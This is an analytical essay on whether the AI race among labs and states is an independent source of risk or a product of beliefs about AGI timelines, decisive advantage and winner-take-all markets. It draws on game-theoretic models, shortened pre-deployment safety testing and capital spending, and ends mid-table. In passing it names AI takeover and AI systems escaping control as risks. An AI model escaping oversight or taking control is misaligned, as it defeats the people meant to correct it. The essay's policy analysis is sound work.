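# Whether the AI race is an independent cause of risk or a product of beliefs about timelines and advantage

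## What it means for a race to be an independent cause

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Writers on the dangers of AI often list the race as a danger in its own right, because developers in a hurry take fewer precautions. But developers have reasons to hurry: some expect very powerful AI within a few years, some expect whoever builds it first to dominate everyone else, and some expect a single firm to end up with most of the market. If those expectations produce the race, changing them should slow it and reduce the risks of haste, but changing them would do much less if companies and states would race anyway.

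On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had worked on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for six months, but they got only days for the newer o3. The sources in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* attributed this to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

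So the people closest to the decision blamed the rivals. Yet keeping pace matters only to a company that expects to lose something by falling behind, and how much it expects to lose depends on what it thinks is coming. Would OpenAI have tested for six months if its rivals had been years behind? Would it have done so with the same rivals at its heels, but with powerful AI forty years off and no special prize for the first to build it? Nobody outside the company can answer either question from the newspaper report. OpenAI also had an explanation of its own, which was that automated tests had made the work more efficient. If that is right, the shorter tests may not have been a *risky choice* at all, that is, a decision that trades safety for speed. (Automating AI research before anyone can properly oversee it would be another such choice.)

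### How hard rivals are racing

*Race intensity* is how much money and compute rivals use, and how much risk they accept, to move faster because others are competing. It is hard to measure because evidence of speed rarely shows how much of that speed is due to competition.

Spending is the easiest sign of a race to find. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned $720–740 billion for the full year. But *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) points out that the same quarter's results also showed strong demand for AI. A monopolist facing that demand would also build data centres, so the spending alone does not show that a race caused it.

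The time between releases depends on what counts as a release. Google shipped four of its small, cheap Flash models in 106 days in 2026, but the flagship its chief executive had promised for June had still not appeared by early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which estimates the release cadence of eight leading labs from benchmark records, leaves out several benchmarks because minor variants appear on them far more often than flagship models do. Releases also lag behind what labs have developed, so a lab could race for months without releasing anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this lag in a mathematical model of two competing firms, where a firm's internal capabilities become visible only some time after it has reached them.

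Length of testing seems to be the measure closest to the danger, but it may also be the most misleading. The blogger miclchen gathered the published figures for outside testers in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had GPT-4.5 for seven days in early 2025, worked on o3 for between 15 days and three weeks that April, and spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. These periods all seem short compared with the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most such evaluations, but they do not shrink steadily. They are also hard to compare with the six months for GPT-4, because OpenAI's own document gives only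 the date when it began recruiting outside experts.

Calendar time also doesn't measure how much testers can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists limited access and limited information alongside lack of time as threats to rigour. Tests can also shrink for reasons unrelated to rivals. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had reversed the request by October 2026. Anyone who measured the intensity of the race by the length of British tests would have wrongly attributed the effect of this diplomatic decision to commercial pressure.

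Economists can define the quantity more cleanly in a model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures a lab's speed by the share of its compute that goes to capability research rather than to safety research or serving customers. He then compares the share competing labs choose with the share a common rule would set for all of them. This comparison comes close to measuring how much faster labs move "because others are competing," though only within the model.

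### The beliefs said to cause the race

The race is supposed to result from three *upstream beliefs*: that timelines are short, that the first mover gains a decisive advantage, and that markets are winner-take-all. A *timeline* is how long someone expects it to take to reach a given level of AI. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes as systems that pursue complex goals on their own over long periods and match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A *winner-take-all market* is one in which the leading firm gets nearly all the profit. Donald Trump's "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", quoted in September in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), could express either of the last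 two beliefs.

People who hold one of these beliefs often hold the others, but none of them implies another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state with AI at level 30 may be able to dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. Someone could therefore expect AGI in three years, with several developers reaching it within months of each other, and still see no decisive advantage for the first. Laggards can also reduce the leader's advantage by stealing its model or sabotaging its data centres. Someone else could think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) is half a century away and still expect it to settle who rules the world. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a decisive military advantage would need a very sudden jump in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The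 early arrival of AGI would not guarantee either.

The belief about the market is also separate. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The ten biggest models took 88% of the revenue from paid models in a typical week, but a leading model's share halved within twelve weeks, and newer models from other firms took four fifths of what it lost. Buyers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line of text, so the figures probably overstate the turnover among large companies with long contracts. The market was also growing so fast that a model could lose most of its share while its revenue hardly fell. Still, a firm in such a market has a reason to release its next model soon, even if it thinks AGI is far off and expects no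 lasting winner.

The definition of "race" can settle whether a race is an independent cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word only for a contest with a finishing line, and they consider a decisive strategic advantage the only plausible one. Under that definition, nobody can be in an AGI race without believing that such an advantage is attainable, so the race depends on that belief. They also conclude that there was no AGI race in 2025, citing low government investment and the free movement of staff between labs. Race intensity, by contrast, is a matter of degree and requires no finishing line, which leaves open whether firms competing only for near-term customers are also racing.

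### From beliefs to risky choices

In the simplest causal chain, beliefs about timelines and advantage intensify the race, and a more intense race leads to risky choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual account of the second link, in which one company cuts its safety tests to release sooner, the others feel pressure to match it, and all end up with less safety than they would have preferred while their relative positions hardly change.

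On a second path, the beliefs lead directly to risky choices, even without a rival. A lab with no competitors that was sure AGI was near might still rush, because AGI could cure diseases and each month of delay would postpone those cures. It might also think that safety researchers need more capable models to study, so going slowly would help them little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report both as arguments for racing, but neither depends on having a competitor. Talk of a race could have a similar effect. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk, either of which might encourage people to cut corners.

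Other factors also contribute to the race, including pressure from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and Mills describes the pressure on both to justify their valuations with ever better models. Racing may in turn strengthen beliefs about timelines and advantage. With so many possible causal paths, we could infer little about what caused what from finding that labs that race hard also test briefly.

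"Independent" can mean at least three things in this picture.

- The race is *independent in origin* if it has sources other than the upstream beliefs, so that some of it would remain without them.
- It is *independent in variation* if actors who hold the same upstream beliefs race with different intensity.
- It is *independent in effect* if changing the race while the beliefs stay fixed would change the risk.

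Gan's model shows how these can differ. Three labs compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The rule changes neither the technology nor the prize, so within the model the race is strongly independent in effect. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration rather than an estimate.

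The race is much less independent in origin. Gan separates the contest for the prize from the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger a lab creates that falls on others and so does not restrain the lab. Removing the contest first, as would happen if labs stopped believing in the prize, eliminates more than nine tenths of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less if the externality is removed first, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives extra weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first leaves 31% of the gap.

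These figures have two limitations. First, Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research and then set the strength of the contest to whatever would produce that result, so its estimated strength includes everything the other forces don't account for. Second, the prize may consist partly of revenue that labs can already see rather than guess at, and to that extent the race has a source outside the upstream beliefs.

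The opposite combination is also possible. Labs might race only to win customers, and might have run short tests even without a race because they are convinced their models are harmless. Their race would be independent in origin, but slowing it would not lengthen their tests.

Independence in variation is the hardest of the three to observe. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which, according to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, forced OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". The release changed OpenAI's competitive position, but it was also evidence of how fast AI is moving, so OpenAI's beliefs may have changed at the same time.

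### Why a shared cause matters when people multiply probabilities

Many arguments about AI catastrophe assign a probability to each of a series of steps and multiply them: labs race, they shorten their tests, they hand research to AI systems they cannot oversee, and one of those systems escapes control. This is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but not if the steps share a cause and each is estimated separately. Labs may be likely to take all the risky steps if they believe that AGI is near and that the first to build it wins, and unlikely to take any otherwise. The steps would then tend to occur together, and multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance that all of them happen. It would also hide how much a change in the shared belief could reduce the risk, since that change would lower several probabilities at once. The reduction would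 be smaller if the race also had causes independent of that belief, because labs would still have some reason to race.

The shared cause can lie in the technology as well as in people's beliefs. Katzke and Futerman point out that losing control of the system is most likely under the same very rapid growth in capability that would give the first developer a decisive advantage. Anyone who comes to think such an advantage is more likely should therefore also think loss of control is more likely.

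When a single disaster would be enough for catastrophe, risks with separate causes add up to a greater overall danger than risks with a shared cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, including AI takeover, deliberate misuse and preventive war, and argue that these rest on substantively different assumptions. If the risks shared a cause, they would tend to occur in the same possible futures, and more futures would avoid all five. They also note that some of the risks may work against each other. Evidence that AI systems reliably obey their owners, for example, makes takeover less likely but misuse by those owners more likely.

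### Two games

Game theory can describe when beliefs force a race and when they only allow one. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A *prisoner's dilemma* has only one equilibrium, and both players dislike it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the views of people who advocate racing, with A's payoff first in each cell.

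| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 each would get if both held back.

A *trust dilemma* differs only in that each player prefers restraint if the other restrains. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence looks like this, because the dangers of war and loss of control make even racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

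| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. The outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet for A if A thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one in nine. The numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would be the better bet only if A thought B would probably hold back too.

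The upstream beliefs affect the payoffs in these games. The 4 in the prisoner's dilemma is the value of racing alone and winning, and doubts about decisive advantage lower it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce it to 3, reduce the payoff from a mutual race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, since A does as well by racing as by holding back if B holds back (3 against 3) and better if B races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt about B gives A a reason to race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, which requires a stronger belief in the dangers or a weaker belief in the value of winning.

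In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone with the same payoffs races, so the race has no independence in variation, although an enforceable rule could still stop it without changing anyone's beliefs. In a trust dilemma, two pairs of rivals could hold identical beliefs about timelines and advantage, and one pair might race while the other held back. The difference would lie in what each side expected its rival to do. That expectation is also a belief, so someone could still call the race a product of beliefs. But it is a belief about the rival, so inspections might correct it, while a better forecast of when AGI will arrive would not.

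## The view that beliefs about timelines and advantage produce the race

On the *belief-first view*, race intensity follows from the upstream beliefs and would fade with them. The view is at its most convincing when we look at the reasons people give for racing and ask what those reasons depend on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it as an argument about what is in a state's own interest. The state they usually have in mind is the United States. The argument has four assumptions:

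1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or probably will.

A state that accepts all four has reason to avoid rules that would slow it down and to try to slow its competitors, but the argument depends on all four.

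If AGI were forty years away, there would be less reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that many people would then care less about it, but leads also rarely last that long. Researchers change employers, rivals copy methods, and whole approaches go out of date, so being six months ahead today would hardly affect who finishes first.

If AGI is near but gives nobody a decisive advantage, states would still want good AI for their economies and armies. But they would fear losing the race much less, because the winner could not dominate everyone else and the losers might catch up.

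If it did not matter who held the advantage, a state could let others build AGI. A small ally of the United States, for example, might believe that AGI is imminent and will be decisive, yet be content for the United States to build it. And if nobody else were racing, a state could gain the same advantage without rushing.

The assumptions about feasibility and advantage have a common source. Many people expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do AI research, the resulting systems do it better, and progress accelerates. This would bring AGI sooner and turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Someone who doubts it therefore has less reason to believe either assumption.

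### What advocates of racing believe

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded an investment fund for AGI after OpenAI fired him, accepts all four assumptions. In 2024 he considered AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, he bases his case for decisive advantage on the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might then be as decisive as the coalition's, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a few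 months might be enough.

He also explains how these beliefs lead to risky choices. A country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety work, but a country only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety", and he expects it would race on for fear of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly says that otherwise responsible developers may cut corners if they worry that a rival could turn its lead into a decisive advantage.

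Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty, because he thinks a government that believes AI is powerful enough to be dangerous will also believe it is powerful enough to confer dominance. If he is right, it would be hard to make governments fear AI without also making them want to have it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the stakes of being first rise with how important one thinks AI is, but concludes that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter.

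The heads of the leading labs have expressed similar beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both said that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei has also written of "robust military superiority", which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats as his version of decisive advantage.

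American policy documents fit the view less well. In 2024 a congressional commission on China did recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the official page for *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a "race to achieve global dominance", mentions neither AGI nor any date. On the plan's website, the administration argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits, an argument that doesn't depend on AGI being possible.

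It is also hard to tell whether such statements reveal the causes of the race or only help to win support for it. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this story benefits the companies that tell it. OpenAI, for instance, has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material.

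Governments' actions may be better evidence of what they believe than their statements. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that he did better on computing and energy than on politics. He had expected governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead. A government that thought a lead of a few months would decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to loosen its export controls. So the belief in decisive advantage may be stronger in the labs than in Washington.

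Some arguments for speed don't depend on winning. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. Accelerating could shorten that period. This argument also relies on a belief about timelines, but it gives even someone who expects no decisive advantage a reason to hurry.

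### Why the beliefs multiply

A simple game shows why the three upstream beliefs act more like factors in a product than like separate additions to the pressure to hurry. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get a payoff A, while the other gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Whenever at least one accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophe, misuse or war.

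If the other country keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating is worthwhile when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side multiplies the extra chance of winning from accelerating by how much more the winner gets than the loser. Say the winner's payoff A is 100, the loser's payoff B is 20, and x is 0.3. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. It would be worth nothing if the loser also got 100, however near AGI was, or if speed had no effect on who came first, however large the prize.

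When the reward for speed exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When c exceeds the reward, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

Timelines come in when Abraham and colleagues let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does the countries earn something from ordinary AI. To see the effect, keep the numbers above and set c at 2. Let each country earn 3 per round if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. Both have agreed to hold back, and if either breaks the agreement, both will accelerate from then on. If AGI takes two rounds to arrive on average, keeping the agreement is worth 63 to each country and breaking it is worth 69. If AGI takes ten rounds on average, keeping it is worth 87 and breaking it about 79. Nothing has changed except the timeline, and the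 countries go from racing to restraint. (These numbers are only an illustration of the formulas in the report, which does not try to estimate any of them.)

This result strongly supports the belief-first view, but it depends on the threat of retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one pace and stick to it whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, these countries hold back only if mutual restraint has a higher payoff in the meantime than accelerating alone. In the example, mutual restraint yields 3 and accelerating alone yields 4, so no timeline is long enough to make them hold back. The same would be true in reality if the faster developer earned more every year from its products.

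A longer timeline can even make the race worse. When AGI is two rounds away and c is 20, the danger outweighs the gain of 16 from going faster, so fear keeps both countries at the baseline pace. When AGI is ten rounds away, the catastrophe is just as bad, but the countries have more rounds in which to collect the extra income from going faster, so they no longer hold back. Arguing that AGI is distant could therefore intensify a race if fear of catastrophe is what restrains the racers now.

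The model assumes that AGI is certain to come, that firms do what their governments choose, and that both countries have the same estimates of the prize and the danger. It can't predict what would happen if China and the United States disagreed about when AGI will arrive, which seems at least as likely as agreement.

### Near and distant prizes

In an earlier model, timelines affect safety even more strongly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers competing in pairs to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. Getting there takes a number of steps, each of which brings a small benefit from intermediate products. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they tie. A developer can follow safety precautions, which take resources, or ignore them and move 1.5 times as fast. One that always ignores them risks a disaster that wipes out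 everything it has earned, and it may also be caught in any given step and lose that step's benefit.

The table applies their payoff formulas to a final prize of 10,000, a benefit of 4 per step and a safety cost of 1. A developer that always cuts corners has a 60% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of being caught in each step. The entries are its average payoffs per step.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
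|---|---|---|
| **Prize 100 steps away: careful** | 51 | 0.84 |
| **Prize 100 steps away: cuts corners** | 61 | 31 |
| **Prize a million steps away: careful** | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| **Prize a million steps away: cuts corners** | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Whatever its rival does, a competitor does better by being careful when the prize is far away and by cutting corners when it is near, even though cutting corners will probably end in disaster. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases.

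Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who choose strategies by imitation, with the less successful tending to copy the more successful. Some developers start out careful and then match whatever their rival did last. When the prize is near, corner-cutting spreads unless the chance of disaster is above about 78%, even though everyone would be better off being careful once that chance is above 33%. Between those two figures, developers end up doing what is worse for all of them, and this range grows with the number of competitors. When the prize is distant, careful strategies mostly take over, and Han and colleagues suggest that in some conditions society would gain if developers took more risks.

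In a contest between consistently careful and consistently careless developers, the number of steps and the final prize affect the payoffs only through their ratio. A prize of a million that is 10,000 steps away has the same effect as a prize of 10,000 that is 100 steps away. So a long timeline doesn't guarantee safety if people expect a large enough prize at the end. Someone who thinks the winner will control the future may hurry even if they expect the contest to last for decades. However, people tend to discount distant rewards, which the model leaves out.

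Every developer in the model also knows the true distance, while real developers only have forecasts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that talk about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, but they leave this for later work. Their result supports the belief-first view only if we assume that developers respond to their expectations as the simulated ones respond to the true distance. That assumption seems reasonable for a lab planning its next three years, but the model does not establish it.

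### When the winner takes everything

In both of these models, enough danger can restrain a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which it can't, because of what the paper assumes about the prize. Two players can deploy AGI, and each must decide whether to go first or let the other do so. The AGI is worth V if it turns out to be aligned (if it does what its makers intend), which has probability π. The player that deploys it pays an investment cost I, and the other gets a share S of the value. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer a loss D.

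- Leading is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Following is worth SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose that deploying AGI takes an investment of 10 and has an 80% chance of alignment, that both players lose 100 if alignment fails, and that the follower gains nothing. A player will go first if AGI is worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. At a value of 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 14, but the follower expects to lose 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the threshold for going first would still be 12.5, while the break-even value would rise to 262.5. Tan concludes that even a serious accident,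 if humanity survived it, would not slow such a race.

Belief in a winner-take-all prize accounts for nearly all of the racing in this model. If the follower could count on 40% of the value, neither player would have a reason to go first until AGI was worth 62.5, which with these numbers is also the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two players combined. With an equal split, neither would ever gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the proceeds and financial liability that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AGI. For the belief-first view, this suggests that changing what people expect the loser to get might be more effective than persuading them that AI is dangerous.

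However, Tan compares leading only with following. If both players could wait, then at a value of 20 each would get 0 and avoid an expected loss of 14 or 20. He omits this option deliberately because he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* lets both sides refrain, and the chance of catastrophe then matters again. Whether that chance cancels out therefore depends on what each side believes about its rival as well as about the prize.

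Tan also lets each player believe it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player puts its own chance of producing aligned AGI at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of losing 100 by 10 percentage points, which is enough on its own to cover the investment of 10. The player would be willing to deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to stop its rival from deploying one more likely to be misaligned. In this version, greater danger speeds up the race. Tan sees the same reasoning in Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to what he considered misaligned work at OpenAI and Google.

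### The assumption about rivals

The main objection to the belief-first view is that beliefs about timelines, decisive advantage and markets don't seem to be enough to produce a race. The argument for racing has a fourth assumption, which is that someone else is racing. A state could hold the other three beliefs and still see no urgency if it thought it had no competitors.

Defenders of the view can reply that rivals race for the same reasons. The evidence that AGI is near and decisive is mostly public, so anyone persuaded by it should expect others to be persuaded too. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner applies this reasoning to China. He expects the Chinese leadership to notice the same revenues, enormous computing clusters and leaps in capability as everyone else, to "wake up to AGI", and then to compete with all its strength. He does not claim that it was already doing so in 2024.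 Katzke and Futerman likewise trace a race between states to two conditions, that superintelligence promises a decisive military advantage and that states know it does. On this account, we should expect the fourth assumption to hold once the others are widely believed.

The reply seems right about how such a race could start, but it has two weak points. First, the same evidence may persuade one government and not another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research that finds little sign of China pursuing an AGI race, and anyone who infers China's intentions from American beliefs could miss this. Second, a state may hold all the relevant beliefs about timelines and advantage and still choose not to race because it also fears losing control of the technology. Its rival would then be wrong to infer a race from their shared beliefs.

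The RAND model also has a difficulty. If a country expects its rival to accelerate, it will bear the cost c whatever it does, so the danger no longer gives it a reason to hold back. Leaving aside what it earns in the meantime, it should accelerate if being first is worth any more than being second. A country may need to believe in decisive advantage to start a race against a restrained rival, but once each side expects the other to race, a modest advantage is enough to keep both going. Persuading them that the winner will gain a lot rather than everything might change little.

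A weaker form of the belief-first view is consistent with this. Beliefs about timelines and advantage explain why a race begins and how much the racers are willing to sacrifice for speed, while expectations about rivals help explain why it continues.

### What should happen when beliefs change

If the view is right, we should expect changes in belief to come before changes in behaviour. Labs that move their AGI forecasts decades later would spend less on getting ahead and give their testers more time, even if their rivals were as close as before. A lab whose own research led it to expect AGI sooner would hurry before any competitor had done anything new.

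The effect of each belief should also depend on the others. News that AGI is further away should slow down people who expect the winner to take everything, but make little difference to people who expect the gains to spread widely. Evidence that followers catch up quickly should slow a race even if AGI is due next year, unless the racers already assume that their rivals will rush. We would expect neither pattern if each belief simply added its own separate pressure to race.

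Comparing developers is another way to test the belief-first view. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks, and Abraham and colleagues report that he described this as necessary to win the AGI race. If the view is right, leaders of a company in the same market who expected neither AGI nor a lasting winner would not make such demands, or would make them only for reasons unrelated to their rivals.

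The models predict different responses to new evidence of danger. Such evidence could make careful development the better choice in Han and colleagues' model, or make mutual restraint possible in the RAND model. In Tan's model, it would not delay deployment and might hasten it among people who trust themselves more than their rivals. A serious AI accident that left beliefs about timelines and the prize unchanged would therefore help show which version of the view is right, if any. If developers no longer expected AGI or a lasting winner but kept shortening their tests to keep up with one another, that would be strong evidence against every version.

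## The view that competition would push labs to hurry without those beliefs

On the *competition-first view*, rivalry, profit and mistrust would produce a race even if nobody expected AGI soon or thought the first to build it would dominate the rest. AI companies already compete for customers, staff and investment. A company that fell six months behind might earn less that year, whatever its chief executive believed about AGI.

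### Customers, staff, capital and states

Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, more than Google, Microsoft or Meta, and expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. In October remarks to investors quoted by Fitzgerald, its executives gave only commercial reasons and did not mention superintelligence. They said businesses wanted to run both their AI and their ordinary computing on Amazon's cloud, and those that spent on AI also bought more storage and networking. They thought the cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. They conceded that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in".

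Demand gives a firm a reason to build AI, but it is a reason to hurry only if early customers are worth more than late ones. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons to think they are. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. People also find it hard to replace an assistant that has learned their habits. Advantages like these could last for years without letting anyone dominate the world. Choi and colleagues also point out that a lab with better models can build the next ones faster. This reason is closer to the beliefs about timelines and advantage, because it is a mild version of the intelligence explosion.

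A lab that slows down may also lose researchers who want to work on the most capable models, and may find it harder to raise money. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that infrastructure costs have forced some of Microsoft's rivals to rely more on capital markets. OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for valuations above a trillion dollars in their planned share sales. Martin argues in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the market's likely reaction gives their leaders a strong reason not to slow down, even if they sincerely want to. AI stocks fell in the week those leaders called for a slowdown.

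Investors don't always reward speed, though. In the summer of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its spending plans and reported negative free cash flow, and its shares fell by 7%, according to The Next Web. A trillion-dollar valuation also makes sense only to someone who expects enormous profits. So the pressure from investors may partly come from beliefs about timelines and advantage, held by shareholders instead of the lab.

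States have similar reasons to hurry. Choi and colleagues note that governments may neglect AI's risks when they think managing them would make their industries less competitive. They cite the American plan to "remove red tape" and the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of its AI Act. A government could support either policy while regarding AI as an ordinary industrial technology. A defence ministry that mistrusts a rival and cannot see what that rival is doing with AI also has reason to fear better drones and cyberattacks, and to prepare for them, even if it thinks superintelligence is a fantasy.

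### Danger that falls on others

These pressures explain why firms want to move fast, and the hazard externality helps explain why they accept so much danger. Choi and colleagues begin with a company that has no competitor. If its product is safe, the company makes a profit of 1 and consumers gain C. If the product is unsafe, the company pays L in damages, while society loses D.

Suppose C and L are both 1 and D is 9. A company that must release now or never will release if the chance that its product is unsafe is below 50%, but society gains only if that chance is below about 18%. In this model, the company's interests match society's if its liability, L, rises to D / (1 + C), which here is 4.5.

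This gap between private and social interests exists even without a rival or any belief about AGI. Competition widens it because a disaster at one lab can also ruin the others. A monopolist would bear all of the industry's losses from a disaster, but each of three equal competitors would bear only a third.

### Firms that doubt AGI and firms that expect it

If competition is enough to make firms hurry, firms whose leaders doubt that AGI is near should hurry too. Microsoft is the best case because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has spoken about AGI so often. In early 2025 he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI and said he would look for faster economic growth instead, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. Later that year, in Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's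 Curse"*, he argued that the profits from AI would go to the platform rather than to whoever built the best model. A forum post, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, infers from another interview that he did not expect AGI any time soon, though Nadella did not say so outright.

Yet Microsoft spent on a similar scale to its rivals. These are the firms' capital spending plans for 2026, in billions of dollars, as Fitzgerald collected them during the year.

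| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| **Google** | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| **Microsoft** | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| **Meta** | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |

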